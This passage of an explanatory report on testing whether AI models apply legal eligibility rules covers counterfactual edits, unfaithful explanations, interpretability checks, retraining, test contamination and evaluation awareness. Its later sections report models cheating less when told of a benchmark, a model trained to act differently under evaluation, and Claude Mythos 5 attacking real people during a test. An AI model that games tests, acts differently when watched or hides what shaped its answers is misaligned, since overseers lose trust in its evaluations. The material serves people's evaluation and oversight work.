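The experiment most relevant to testing conditions is about eligibility for clinical trials, which resembles eligibility for the welfare benefit. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) examined systems built on GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 that give reasons for rejecting a patient. The researchers edited each patient's record so that the stated reasons no longer applied, then asked again. If those reasons had been complete and genuine, the system should have accepted the patient. The systems did so in 26.6% to 65.0% of cases, depending on the system.

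A clinician judged only about 80% of a sample of the edits to be valid. But even if every invalid edit had left the decision unchanged, the best system's rate would rise only to about 81%. The equivalent in the welfare office would be a claimant who learns she has too much capital, spends it, and gets rejected again.

In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) kept the facts of legal cases fixed and changed the law the model had to apply. For example, a model had to decide whether some facts violated the right to private life, and then whether the same facts violated the ban on torture. The models named the correct legal authority in 66.7–100% of their answers, but the prompt told them to name one, and they usually did so by restating the question.

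The verdict doesn't always need to change, because the same facts may violate both rights or neither. The figures for confidentiality agreements are easier to interpret, because Sadhu and colleagues also report them separately for cases where the correct answers differed. Six models changed their verdicts in 50.0–66.7% of these cases, whereas a model that applied the named obligation correctly would have done so in every case. There were only 12 such cases per model, and the models were fairly small, so the exact percentages mean little, but naming the right law was clearly poor evidence that a model had applied it.

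#### Reasons that go unmentioned

A model's explanation may also omit something that affected its answer. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) searched for such omissions in seven language models' decisions on job candidates, loans and university admissions. On the loan task, they added a sentence about the applicant's religion to otherwise identical applications. Over 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision changed, the model cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem for one applicant and as acceptable for the other.

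Testers who read only a model's final answer can also miss signs that it used a misleading hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studied reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, and analysed 10,506 cases in which such a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4% of them the model mentioned the hint in its working but not in its final answer, and in 11.8% it mentioned the hint in neither. A tester who read only the final answers would have missed about two thirds of the cases. Reading the working as well would have caught most of those, though the study counted mentions by keyword, and a model can mention a hint without admitting that it influenced the answer.

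#### Comparing a model's reasons with an expert's

Older classifiers don't write explanations, but software can pick out the passages that most affect their output. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal experts disagree with rationale extraction techniques*, used two extraction methods on a model that predicts violations in cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The model was reasonably accurate, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.77. For ten cases, a legal expert read only the extracted passages and judged whether they supported a violation and whether they were enough to establish one. The passages did neither in nine of the ten cases with one method and in seven with the other.

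Many of the passages were fragments such as "stated that, based" or a string of section numbers. This could mean that the model relies on legally meaningless cues, or that the extraction methods broke up the real reasons. We can't tell which from this study, and ten cases is a small sample. With a dedicated test set, the tester avoids this problem by changing a legally meaningful fact and observing the verdict.

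### What access to the internals adds

Someone with full access to a model can also look for conditions in its internal activity. One popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity down into many patterns, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers then inspect the inputs that activate a pattern to work out what it represents. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that the tool may do worse than simpler methods when researchers already know which concept they want, but is good at finding concepts nobody had listed, including ones that bias a model's output. Each of these concepts could be the basis for a new set of cases in a test suite.

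Researchers risk finding patterns that mean nothing. *Position: Don't Just “Fix it in Post”* (2026) points out that sparse autoencoders give plausible results even on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. It recommends treating an interpretation as a hypothesis that should predict when the model will fail.

Researchers usually guard against false discoveries by intervening. They copy part of the model's internal activity on one input into its run on another, and check that the output changes as expected. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this check can also mislead. For example, one could add a unit to a language model that records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman but feeds into nothing else, so the model behaves exactly as before. A search method can still combine this unused unit with the signal the model uses to choose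 between "is" and "are". Copying the combination from a sentence about a woman into one about a man then changes the verb, as if the model had a rule that women take plural verbs.

Sutter and colleagues found such false features in real models, in grammatical agreement and in adding two-digit numbers. They conclude that passing an intervention test is necessary but not sufficient. In the imagined example, a minimal pair would show that the feature is false, because the model writes "is" after both "the man" and "the woman".

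### Using each method to improve the other

Feature-importance methods, a model's stated reasons and inspection of its internals can all point to a factor without needing a list of conditions to test. If a welfare model used the claimant's postcode, SHAP might reveal it, while a suite built from the six conditions could easily miss it. None of these methods reliably shows whether the model uses a condition correctly, with the cut-off in the right place and the effect in the right direction. Dedicated tests measure this, but only for the conditions listed in advance.

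It makes sense to use the first group to find candidate patterns and the tests to check them. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates a version of this for text classifiers. A language model reads training examples and suggests surface patterns that might reveal the label, writing each as a short piece of code that checks whether a text contains the pattern. The program keeps the patterns that are associated with a particular label in the data, and repeats that test on held-out examples. For instance, "never" is much more common in sentence pairs labelled as contradictions.

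A pattern in the data may have no effect on the model, so the program then edits the pattern out of real examples without changing their meaning and checks whether the prediction changes. On natural language inference, this confirmed nine of ten suspected patterns for BERT but only six for RoBERTa, a similar model trained on the same data. On sentiment analysis, it confirmed none. A tester relying on the correlations alone would have wrongly reported faults in both models.

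Arcuschin and colleagues followed the same plan, with a language model proposing factors after reading only 30 inputs for each task. When they planted hidden biases in a model through its instructions, the method found 85% of them. It can't find a bias that the language model doesn't propose, so it adds to the list of factors to test but doesn't complete it. They suggest having experts propose factors too.

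For the welfare benefit, a tester could run SHAP first and build test cases from any surprising results. If an irrelevant feature has high importance, the tester can add pairs of claimants who differ only in that feature. If sex has low importance, the tester can add more men aged 60 to 64. Even if distance and patient type have high importance, the tester still needs to test all four combinations of the two, because the networks trained on 50,000 cases would have passed the SHAP check but failed the combination test.

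LIME can also help explain a failed test. If a model accepts a 40-year-old who meets the other five conditions, running LIME on her case may show what outweighed her age. A large weight on her contributions, for example, would suggest a rival rule in which a good record makes up for being too young. The tester can check this by giving other 40-year-olds either four or five paid years and comparing the decisions.

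## Models that have been trained on the tests or recognise them

When a suite shows that a model ignores a condition, the model's developers usually try to fix this by training it on more cases like the ones it got wrong. This often works, but a high score afterwards is weaker evidence that the model uses the condition than the same score from a model that never saw such cases. A high score is also weaker evidence when published tests end up in a model's training data, or when a model can distinguish tests from real use.

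### Repairing a model with single-failure data

The obvious way to fix the welfare networks is to train them on single-failure data. Steging and colleagues trained new networks on 50,000 such cases and ran them on the same test sets as before. The table gives the averages for networks with one hidden layer.

| Training data (50,000 cases) | Ordinary test set | Single-failure data | Age set | Distance set |
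|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-failure | 99.80% | 80.98% | 60.22% | 64.44% |
| Single-failure | 99.64% | 98.53% | 98.51% | 97.17% |

The number of training claimants rejected for their age alone explains most of the gain. In 50,000 mixed-failure cases, about 4,170 claimants are designed to fail the age condition, but under the value ranges that Steging and colleagues list, each has only a 0.7% chance of meeting the other five conditions. So only about 29 are rejected for their age alone, compared with about 4,170 in the single-failure data.

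With only 2,400 training cases, the repair was less effective and reduced ordinary accuracy more. Scores on the age and distance sets rose to about 86%, while accuracy on the ordinary test set fell from 99% to about 96%. The networks probably made most of their new mistakes by rejecting eligible claimants, because ineligible claimants in that test set usually fail several conditions and are easy to reject. If so, the repaired networks rejected nearly 8% of the people who qualified. A benefits office might reasonably prefer the unrepaired networks until it had more data.

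Bench-Capon's results show why the dedicated sets are still needed after a network has been retrained to repair it. His retrained networks put pensionable age about 15 years too low, and their output changed gradually with distance, with the turning point at around 40 miles instead of 50. Even so, the network with one hidden layer scored 97.91% on single-failure data. A program with age cut-offs of 45 and 50 and no other errors would score about 98% on that data, because only a twelfth of the cases fail on age and it would get three quarters of those right. It would score 85% on the age set.

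A score of 98.51% on the age set does not rule out a fault. Men aged 60 make up 2.5% of the set, so a network that wrongly accepted 60% of them and made no other mistake would score 98.5%. However, after training on 50,000 single-failure cases, the three-layer networks' average response curve changed at the right ages, so a fault that large is unlikely in them.

### Repair with small or faulty data

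Steging and colleagues repeated the repair on the five issues of Article 6, the right to a fair trial. They first trained networks on 5,000 generated cases in which several issues could fail at once, then on 5,000 "tailored" cases in which at most one failed. The table shows the Matthews coefficient, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 100 runs.

| Test set | Original training data | Tailored training data |
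|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | 99.49 | 99.90 |
| Issue 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Issue 2 | 99.80 | 100.0 |
| Issue 3 | 93.09 | 98.34 |
| Issue 4 | 99.99 | 100.0 |
| Issue 5 | 94.94 | 99.08 |

Here the repair improved ordinary performance too. The two weakest issues, which are also the most complicated, gained the most.

Real legal data are seldom this plentiful or clean, so Steging and colleagues separately varied the size of the training set and the share of wrong facts in it. With training sets from 10 to 40,000 cases, the tailored data gave better results at every size, with the greatest advantage for small sets. They then imitated inconsistent records by reversing a percentage of the yes/no facts without changing the verdicts. The tailored data still gave better results until about 30% of the facts were wrong on the ordinary test set, and about 40% on the dedicated sets. This is more tolerance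 than one might expect, because each case has 32 facts, and reversing even 10% of them leaves only about 3% of the cases entirely correct.

They also simulated missing information by replacing facts with a value halfway between yes and no. The tailored data continued to give better results until every fact was missing.

Random reversals tend to cancel out over thousands of cases, but errors in real records are unlikely to. An office that misread one form for ten years, for example, would make the same mistake every time. Steging and colleagues suggest that reversing the verdicts, or whole groups of related facts, would be more realistic. They add that in real cases facts should be missing only where they are irrelevant.

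Getting tailored data is the bigger obstacle. The experiments generated it from the complete rule, but an office that searched 50,000 mixed-failure records for claimants rejected on age alone would find about 29. It would have to invent the rest and ask experts to label them.

### How repair weakens the suite as evidence

Before the repair, the age set was unlike anything in the networks' training data. A rival rule that worked on mixed-failure data could not be expected to work on the age set, so a high score would have been strong evidence that a network used the intended condition. After the repair, a sixth of the ineligible training cases are of the same kind as the ineligible claimants in the age set. The age set is therefore close to an ordinary test set for the repaired network, and any rule that fits single-failure data will do well on it.

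One such rule rejects claimants who fail exactly one condition and accepts everybody else, including people who fail two or more. It scores 100% on single-failure data and on every dedicated set, but about 50% on mixed-failure data, because it accepts nearly all the ineligible claimants. The repaired networks scored 99.64% on mixed-failure data, so they don't follow this rule, but only the old ordinary test set shows that. A tester should therefore rerun every test after a repair, including those the model had already passed.

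In *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (2023), Luz de Araujo and Roth took BERT models already trained on an ordinary task and trained them further on the CheckList suites of Ribeiro and colleagues. When they trained a reading-comprehension model on the suite alone, the share of ordinary questions it answered exactly right fell from 84.58% to 3.82%. Some of these models had learned to answer with the first word of the passage, a full stop or nothing, which is enough to pass many invariance tests. Yet the same models answered nearly all of the suite's labelled questions correctly.

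Mixing ordinary cases into the further training prevented most of this damage. Averaged across the training methods tested, scores on ordinary cases then fell by 1.43 points for sentiment, 0.50 for judging whether two questions mean the same thing, and 1.73 for reading comprehension.

### Whether the gains reach untested behaviour

A repair that teaches a model only the tested behaviours may still be worth having, but the suite score then gives a false picture of everything else. Luz de Araujo and Roth measured the difference by holding back parts of the suite. They call a single tested behaviour a functionality, such as "a negated positive statement is negative", and group related ones into classes, such as negation. They compared three arrangements:

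- The model trains on some cases of every functionality and takes the test on other cases of the same functionalities.
- The model trains on all functionalities except one and takes the test on that one. They repeat this until each has been left out once.
- The model trains on all classes except one and takes the test on the class left out.

Each score below is the harmonic mean, 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*), of performance on ordinary data (*a*) and the average pass rate on the suite (*b*), so it is low if either number is low. The models were trained first on ordinary data and then on a mixture of ordinary data and suite cases.

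| Task | No training on the suite | New cases, familiar functionalities | Functionality left out | Class left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 72.94 | 93.92 | 90.04 | 80.35 |
| Same question or not | 74.70 | 94.25 | 79.16 | 75.89 |
| Reading comprehension | 67.58 | 89.82 | 68.17 | 63.54 |

We can work out the pass rates for sentiment because the ordinary score there is plain accuracy. The model passed about 60% of the suite before training on it and 97% afterwards. It passed 89% of tests for functionalities it had not trained on, and 72% when it had not trained on any functionality in the same class. About a third of the apparent gain therefore carried over to new classes, compared with none in reading comprehension.

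The results varied with the task and the training method. For sentiment, 20 of the 24 combinations of training data and method significantly improved the score on classes left out, by up to 12.84 points. For the question pairs, only seven did, and the best gain was 2.19 points. An earlier study by the same researchers found that hate-speech detectors also generalised within classes but not across them. BERT is far smaller than current language models, which may generalise more broadly from their training, so these figures don't reliably indicate how much a current model would gain. They do show how large an error a tester can make by holding out only individual cases rather than whole classes.

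### Choosing what to hold back

A tester who expects developers to train on part of a suite should hold out whole templates rather than a random sample of cases. Letters built from one template share their wording, so a model trained on 900 of them has learned a good deal about the other 100. Holding out whole conditions is stricter, but what the results show depends on the model.

If the repair data for the small welfare networks contain no claimants who fail on age, every claimant in the data is of pensionable age, and no number of cases about capital or contributions can teach a network where the cut-off lies. A low score on the age set is therefore predictable and would only confirm that the network learns what its data contain. A language model may already have the rule in its instructions but fail to apply all of it. Training such a model on five conditions could teach it to check every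 condition, and testing it on the sixth would show whether that happened.

Holding back a condition also means that claimants will get wrong decisions until the developers fix the fault. To avoid this delay, the developers can use held-out conditions to judge the method of repair. They train six experimental versions, each without a different condition, and the tester runs each version on the condition left out of its training. The developers then train the version they will use on all six. The experiments give evidence of how well this kind of repair generalises, but they don't directly test the final model, for which the tester still needs unused templates.

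Some parts of a condition should not be split between training and testing. In the question-pair suite, "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" and "Is Sophia dating Natalie?" are duplicates, while "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" and "Is Nicole lying to Matthew?" are not. A model trained on only one of these kinds often gave the same label to both. BERT similarly learned from the HANS templates to answer "no" to every passive sentence. The model could do better when Luz de Araujo and Roth left the whole class out of training. The same problem would arise with the distance condition, where a network trained only on in-patients would learn to favour short distances and then fail on out-patients because of how the tester split the data.

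Reserved cases also become less reliable with repeated use. If developers try ten repairs and keep the one that scores best on the reserved templates, they have used those templates to choose the model, so its score will be too high on average. A tester can let developers use one reserved set during development and keep another for a single final run.

### Published tests in the training data

Language models are often exposed to tests by accident, because they learn from text collected from the web, where researchers publish their test suites so that others can check them. The CheckList suites are public, for example, and so are the programs that generate the welfare cases. Someone with only black-box access to a model usually can't find out whether its training data included them.

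The tester doesn't need to correct for a model having read the statute or a description of the benefit, because that is how it learned the rule it is supposed to apply. But if the model has read the test cases with their answers, it may be recalling the answers.

If a model remembers a share *m* of the published letters and gets a share *a* of the others right, its score on the published suite is *m* + (1 − *m*)*a*. A model that gets 80% of new letters right and remembers 30% of the published ones therefore scores 86% on the published suite. A tester would need about 600 published letters and 600 new ones to have an 80% chance of detecting that six-point gap at the usual 5% significance level, provided the two sets are equally hard and the letters are independent.

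Testers have three main ways to avoid the problem:

Private tests keep the answers off the web, but outsiders can't check the labels. Mistakes in published specifications have come to light only because readers could compare the formulas. The questions also don't stay fully secret, because running a test through a company's service sends them to the company. A tester can publish the full list of conditions with a sample of the cases, and release the remaining cases when the suite is retired.

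**Freshly generated tests** prevent a model from relying on recall of individual answers, and the program that generates them can also supply the answers, as the witness-puzzle generator does. But a model can still learn the generator's patterns if its training data included thousands of earlier outputs. It then faces new cases of familiar functionalities, as in the first of Luz de Araujo and Roth's arrangements, where their sentiment model passed 97%. Changing the templates with each release helps more than changing the names and amounts.

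**Reworded variants** of published cases let the tester compare answers case by case, which takes fewer cases than comparing two separate sets. But the results are ambiguous. The score may fall because the new wording is harder to understand, and if it doesn't fall, the model may still have recognised the familiar cases in new words.

Changing the fact that decides the case is more revealing. Suppose the tester changes the 84-year-old claimant's distance from 74 miles to 20, so that she no longer qualifies, and keeps the rest of the published letter. A model that relies on the remembered answer will still accept her, but so will a model that ignores distance. To distinguish the two, the tester should make the same change to some unpublished letters. If the model fails only on the edited versions of published letters, recall is the more likely explanation.

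### Behaviour that depends on being tested

Luz de Araujo and Roth trained a BERT sentiment model further on only the suite's invariance and directional tests. It then called 95.18% of the ordinary film-review sentences negative, but only 0.29% of the suite's labelled test cases. The true shares were 47.25% and 43.42%. The model had learned to treat test sentences and ordinary sentences differently. The two kinds of text looked different, and nothing in the further training penalised treating them differently, so the result doesn't suggest that BERT knew about the test.

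Igor Santos-Grueiro gives a general account of this in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (2026). The paper is about whether tests can establish that a language model is aligned, meaning that it behaves as intended in every situation, but the argument applies equally to whether a model follows an intended rule. It uses four ideas:

- An evaluation regime is a fixed testing procedure. It can produce only a limited set of exchanges between tester and model.
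- A hypothesis is a complete account of how the model would behave in every possible exchange, tested or not.
- A model is evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on some signal that is statistically related to the testing, such as a standard opening instruction. The definition requires no understanding or intent, so the sentiment model would qualify.
- Two hypotheses are indistinguishable under a regime if they give every possible set of test results the same probability.

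The theorem assumes that the tester sees behaviour only in a limited set of exchanges, that models of this kind can make their behaviour depend on the signal, and that two different hypotheses agree on all the tested exchanges but disagree on some others. Under these assumptions, no test using that procedure can tell which hypothesis is true.

The probability of a given exchange depends on the tester's choice of inputs, the signals present during testing, and the model's probability of giving each answer. The first two are the same whichever hypothesis is true, and the third is the same by assumption. The test results therefore have the same probabilities under both, so no analysis of them can distinguish between the hypotheses.

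The third assumption already contains much of the conclusion. Any finite suite fails to separate some pair of rules, even if the model can't recognise the tests. For example, the seven welfare claimants don't show whether a model rejects everyone over 90. If the model can recognise the tests, the rules can also disagree on ordinary cases. A model could treat an ordinary 62-year-old man correctly in every test and wrongly in every real claim, and adding more 62-year-old men to the same recognisable suite would not reveal it.

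#### Two demonstrations

Santos-Grueiro first illustrates the argument with two simulated agents that cross a grid containing a bridge and fatal lava. The first agent always avoids the lava, while the second is careful only when it detects many guardrails and otherwise takes a risky short cut. In the tests, the bridge always has guardrails. Across 100,000 tests, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. When the guardrails were present only half the time, the first failed in 0.024% of runs and the second in 48.381%.

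In the second demonstration, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to print one harmless label when its instructions stated that it was being evaluated and a different one when they stated that it was in normal use. On new prompts with those instructions, it printed the right label every time. A tester who always used the evaluation wording would never have seen the other label.

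The model had learned very little about being tested, though. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the descriptions of the two situations, the model printed the right label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases. In two thirds of the cases it printed neither label, and in the remaining 960 it printed the evaluation label 959 times, whichever situation the instructions described. The experiment shows that ordinary training can make behaviour depend on a fixed phrase, but not that models develop such a dependence on their own, or that this one could recognise a test without being told it was one.

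#### What the theorem leaves open

Santos-Grueiro states that the result does not make testing useless, and that passing a test is no reason to suspect a model of deception. Tests can still show that a model fails. The theorem also does not apply where its assumptions don't hold. For example, a tester can run all 1,024 tort-law cases, which leaves no untested behaviour on which two hypotheses could differ.

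For other models, the paper gives a bound that is more useful to testers than the theorem. Suppose a case is equally likely to come from a test or from real use, and let *I* be the information that everything the model sees carries about which it is (the mutual information, measured in natural units). Then the probability of any action can differ between testing and real use by at most:

√(2*I*)

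If the only cue lets a model guess correctly 60% of the time, *I* is about 0.02, and the share of claimants the model accepts can differ by at most 20 percentage points. A cue that is right 90% of the time allows a difference of up to 80 points. Once *I* exceeds 0.5, the bound is above 100% and restricts nothing. Most models will presumably stay well inside these limits.

Test cases should be hard to tell from real ones. A tester can check this by training a simple text classifier to separate the suite's letters from genuine claims. If the classifier is right 90% of the time, the model under test could use cues at least that reliable. If the classifier fails, that is only weak evidence that the model can't tell them apart, since a large language model may notice differences that the classifier misses. Building letters from real claimants' files and running each one in a separate session removes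 some of the most obvious cues.

### Suspecting a test and acting differently

Current language models often recognise a test without being told that it is one. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

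This figure counts how often the possibility came up. A model can raise the possibility, then dismiss it and behave as it would have anyway, so the figure doesn't measure how often the model was convinced or changed its behaviour. A model that doesn't mention the possibility may still suspect it. AISI also found that recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and can leave specified content out of their written reasoning when told to.

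When a model suspects a test in most runs, the effect of that suspicion is harder to measure. If the model mentions the possibility of a test in 96% of 500 runs, only 20 runs are left to compare with the rest. Those 20 probably differ in other ways, such as being shorter or more realistic, so the comparison would reveal little about the effect of suspicion. The tester has to change something that affects suspicion and see whether the model's decisions also change.

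*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a post by peralice on the forum LessWrong, describes an informal experiment with two Anthropic models. Peralice ran both models on a task where they could cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour.

| Model | Cheating rate without the line | Cheating rate with the line |
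|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model clearly acted differently when told about the benchmark. Peralice did the work in a couple of days on one environment and calls it tentative. The added line may have worked as a hint to behave well, whether or not it changed the model's beliefs about being tested. A third version, with a line about good conduct that doesn't mention a benchmark, would help separate these two effects. If Fable 5.2 already somewhat suspected a test without the line, its cheating rate in real use could be higher than 34%.

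Developers can also look for the effect inside a model. Anthropic gave an investigator access to Mythos 5.2's internal activity to review transcripts of the model's behavioural audits, and a judge scored them. In 43% of transcripts, the score indicated that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, readers can't tell how much to adjust the other results. The 43% and AISI's 96% come from different tests and count different things, so they can't be compared directly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

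Models don't always behave better when they suspect a test. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated too, and gave invalid arguments for it. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

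Good behaviour is harder to interpret. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better in this kind of test because of better training or because they were more aware of being tested. Lower rates of misconduct in the same test can't settle the disagreement, because either cause would produce them.

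A tester can give the welfare model the same letters in two settings, one plainly a test and the other as close as possible to a live claim, and count the decisions that change. Suppose that out of 200 letters, the model decides 12 correctly only in the obvious test and two correctly only in the realistic setting. If the setting made no difference, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur about 1.3% of the time, so the setting probably matters. The score in the realistic setting is then the better estimate of how the model handles live claims, though it may still be too high.

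The office can also check decisions the model has already made outside any test. Some real claimants will have met every condition except age. There may be only a few dozen of them, and someone has to confirm the facts of each claim. But if the model wrongly accepted a much larger share of them than of similar claimants in the suite, the suite's score doesn't describe how the model behaves in use.

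## What a pass or a failure allows one to conclude

If a welfare model accepts a woman of 70 and rejects an otherwise identical woman of 40, its answer depends on age in this case, but the two answers alone don't establish which age rule it follows. A model with a cut-off at 45 would give the same answers, as would one that applies the women's cut-off to men as well. Whether a tester can correctly report that the model uses the age condition depends on what "uses" means and on which other rules the tester has grounds to exclude.

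### What "uses a condition" can mean

For a black box, the definition has to refer only to answers, over a stated range of cases. A model uses a condition over that range if its answers meet two requirements:

- If one case meets the condition and another fails it, the model accepts the first and rejects the second.
- If two cases both meet the condition, or both fail it, the model gives them the same answer.

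The range should contain only cases that meet all the other conditions, because in any other case the correct answer is "no" whether or not this condition is met. Within the range, the two requirements together mean that the model accepts every case that meets the condition and rejects every case that doesn't. A dedicated test set measures how close a model comes to this. If a language model's answers vary from one try to the next, the tester can replace "accepts" with a rate, such as accepting at least 99 times in 100.

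A model responds to a feature if some change in the feature alters some answer. This is a much weaker claim than saying that the model uses the intended condition. The networks trained on 50,000 mixed-failure cases don't use the age condition, but they do respond to age, since they reject about 31% of the claimants who are too young.

The claim should state the range because a model can use a condition over one range but not another. The published age set contains only multiples of five. A network that accepted women from 56 and men from 65 would use the age condition over that set, but not over all whole-number ages.

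### Different processes behind the same answers

This definition does not specify how the model reaches its answers. One program might compare a woman's age with 60 and a man's with 65. Another might add five years to every woman's age and compare everybody with 65. A third might look up the answer in a table of 202 entries, one for each sex at each age from 0 to 100. All three give the same answers, so no test within that range can distinguish them.

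*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, treats this as a basic limit of behavioural testing. According to the review, whether a model that answers varied tests well will also do well on new cases depends on its internal mechanism, which such tests can't identify. Of the three programs, the first two still work for a claimant aged 101, but the table has no entry for her. For claimants aged 0 to 100, the difference doesn't affect anyone's benefit. A tester who needs to predict answers within a range that the suite covers well can therefore manage without knowing the mechanism. Looking inside matters more for predicting answers far outside that range, or for changing one part of the model without disturbing the rest.

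Equal scores are weaker evidence than equal answers. In *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) imagine two negotiators who win the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats. They also give real examples from robotics, where a controller that only switches a motor fully on or fully off can match ordinary controllers on standard benchmarks, although such movements could damage a physical machine. Simple controllers that ignore the robot's sensors can also compete with trained ones, and they keep working when the sensors become unreliable, while the trained ones get much worse. A tester can observe these differences by examining the systems' actions or changing their surroundings, and should try that before concluding that a difference is hidden inside the system.

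### Why a failure proves more than a pass

If a test case is valid and correctly labelled, one wrong answer proves that the model departs from the intended rule on that case. This holds whatever kind of rule the model follows and however many later cases it gets right.

A wrong answer doesn't show why the model failed. If the model accepts a woman of 59, it may ignore age, have a cut-off at 58, let a good contribution record make up for her age, or have misread her letter. A failure also doesn't show that the model can't apply the condition. Cherep and colleagues draw this warning from animal research, where scientists have sometimes missed an ability because they used the wrong method to look for it. A language model that fails on a letter might succeed if the same facts came in a table.

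A pass eliminates only the rival rules that would have failed. For example, a perfect score on the unlawfulness set for Dutch tort law shows the model's answers to 168 of the 1,024 possible cases. Either answer remains possible in each of the other 856, so 2^856 different rules would have earned the same score. Most of these rules are absurd, but the test results alone don't exclude them.

The asymmetry between passes and failures arises for any claim about every case, so it also limits what a tester can conclude about a fault. "The model uses age correctly" covers every case in the range, so one counterexample refutes it. "The model ignores age" also covers every case, so one accepted 40-year-old doesn't prove it, and a pair of claimants who differ only in age but get different answers refutes it. A tester who has seen a few failures can safely write that the model doesn't use age correctly,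 but needs more evidence to write that the model ignores it.

Software testers build this asymmetry into their reports. *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection* (Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) studies a method that gradually builds a model of an unknown system from its responses. At each stage, a program looks for an input that makes the model break a written requirement, then tries that input on the real system. If the real system also breaks the requirement, the tester has found a violation. If the search ends without finding one, the method reports only that it found no evidence of a violation.

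The method was tested on 77 models of real communication software and controllers. Where a complete model could be learned, checking at every stage of learning found violations with 3.4% of the queries needed to complete the model first. On one set of industrial problems, the method found 94% of the violations even though it couldn't learn the full systems. Finding a fault therefore took far fewer queries than learning everything the system does, which a tester would have to do to rule faults out.

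### How assumptions make a pass worth more

A tester who knows what kind of rule the model uses can conclude much more from the same answers. Suppose a benefits form has *n* yes-or-no boxes, and the tester knows that the model accepts a form exactly when certain boxes are all marked "yes". The intended rule requires "yes" in *r* particular boxes, and the tester wants to confirm that the model requires it in those boxes and no others.

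Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, proved that *r* + 1 cases are enough. They were asking how few labelled examples a teacher must show before only one rule fits them all, and they called the number needed for the hardest rule in a class its teaching dimension. A set of examples that leaves only one rule is a teaching set. It also works as a test suite, because a model that answers every case in it correctly must be following that rule. The proof has two steps:

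1. Present a form with "yes" in the *r* required boxes and "no" in all the others. If the model accepts it, the model requires none of the others, because it would have rejected a form with "no" in a box it requires.
2. Change one of the *r* boxes to "no" and present the form again. If the model rejects it, the model must require some box that now says "no". The accepted form has already excluded all of these except the box just changed, so the model requires that one. Repeat this for each of the *r* boxes.

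A shorter suite is enough only if the rule requires every box, in which case the first form is unnecessary. Otherwise, without an accepted form, a model that requires all *n* boxes would pass. Each rejected form can prove the need for only one box, so the suite needs *r* of them. With 20 boxes, six of them required, seven of the 1,048,576 possible forms are enough to identify the rule.

The seven welfare claimants follow the same pattern, but the proof requires every irrelevant box to be marked "no". If one of them were marked "yes" on all seven forms, a model that also required a "yes" in that box would pass.

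Some rules require a "no", as the welfare benefit rule does for absence from the UK. If the model may require "yes" in some boxes and "no" in others, one accepted form can't show that it ignores the irrelevant boxes, because it might require the values they have on that form. Goldman and Kearns add a second accepted form with every irrelevant box reversed, for a total of *r* + 2 cases.

The tester can even discover an unknown rule of the simpler kind, which never requires a "no". *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) describes the standard procedure, which starts with "yes" in every box and changes one box at a time. The model requires a "yes" in exactly those boxes where the change makes it reject the form. For the 20-box form, this takes 20 changed forms, whatever the experts believe the rule to be.

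#### Numerical limits

Similar reasoning works for numbers. Suppose the tester knows that the model accepts women whose age and capital each lie in a fixed range, and that all the other conditions hold. On a graph of age against capital, the accepted women fill a rectangle. Goldman and Kearns show that 2 + 2*d* cases are enough to identify such a region for *d* numerical features: two opposite corners and, for each of these corners, the points just outside it along each feature. With two features this makes six cases, or fewer if a corner lies at the edge of the permitted values.

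For the welfare benefit, with ages from 0 to 100 and capital in whole pounds from £0 to £10,000, four women are enough.

| Age | Capital | Correct answer | What the answer establishes, if the region is a rectangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | £3,000 | Yes | With the next case, the model accepts everyone aged 60 to 100 with up to £3,000 |
| 100 | £0 | Yes | As above |
| 59 | £3,000 | No | The age range does not extend below 60 |
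| 60 | £3,001 | No | The capital range does not extend above £3,000 |

These four answers determine the model's answers for more than a million combinations of age and capital, but only if we assume that the region it accepts is a rectangle. A model that accepts women from 60 and raises the capital limit by £100 for every year over 60 would also answer all four cases correctly. The region it accepts isn't a rectangle, and it would accept a woman of 80 with £4,000, whom the rule excludes, but the four cases don't reveal this.

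#### When no assumption is available

If the tester knows nothing about the form of the rule, a test suite for *n* yes-or-no features must include all 2^*n* cases. If it omits any one, a model that breaks the intended rule only on that case will pass.

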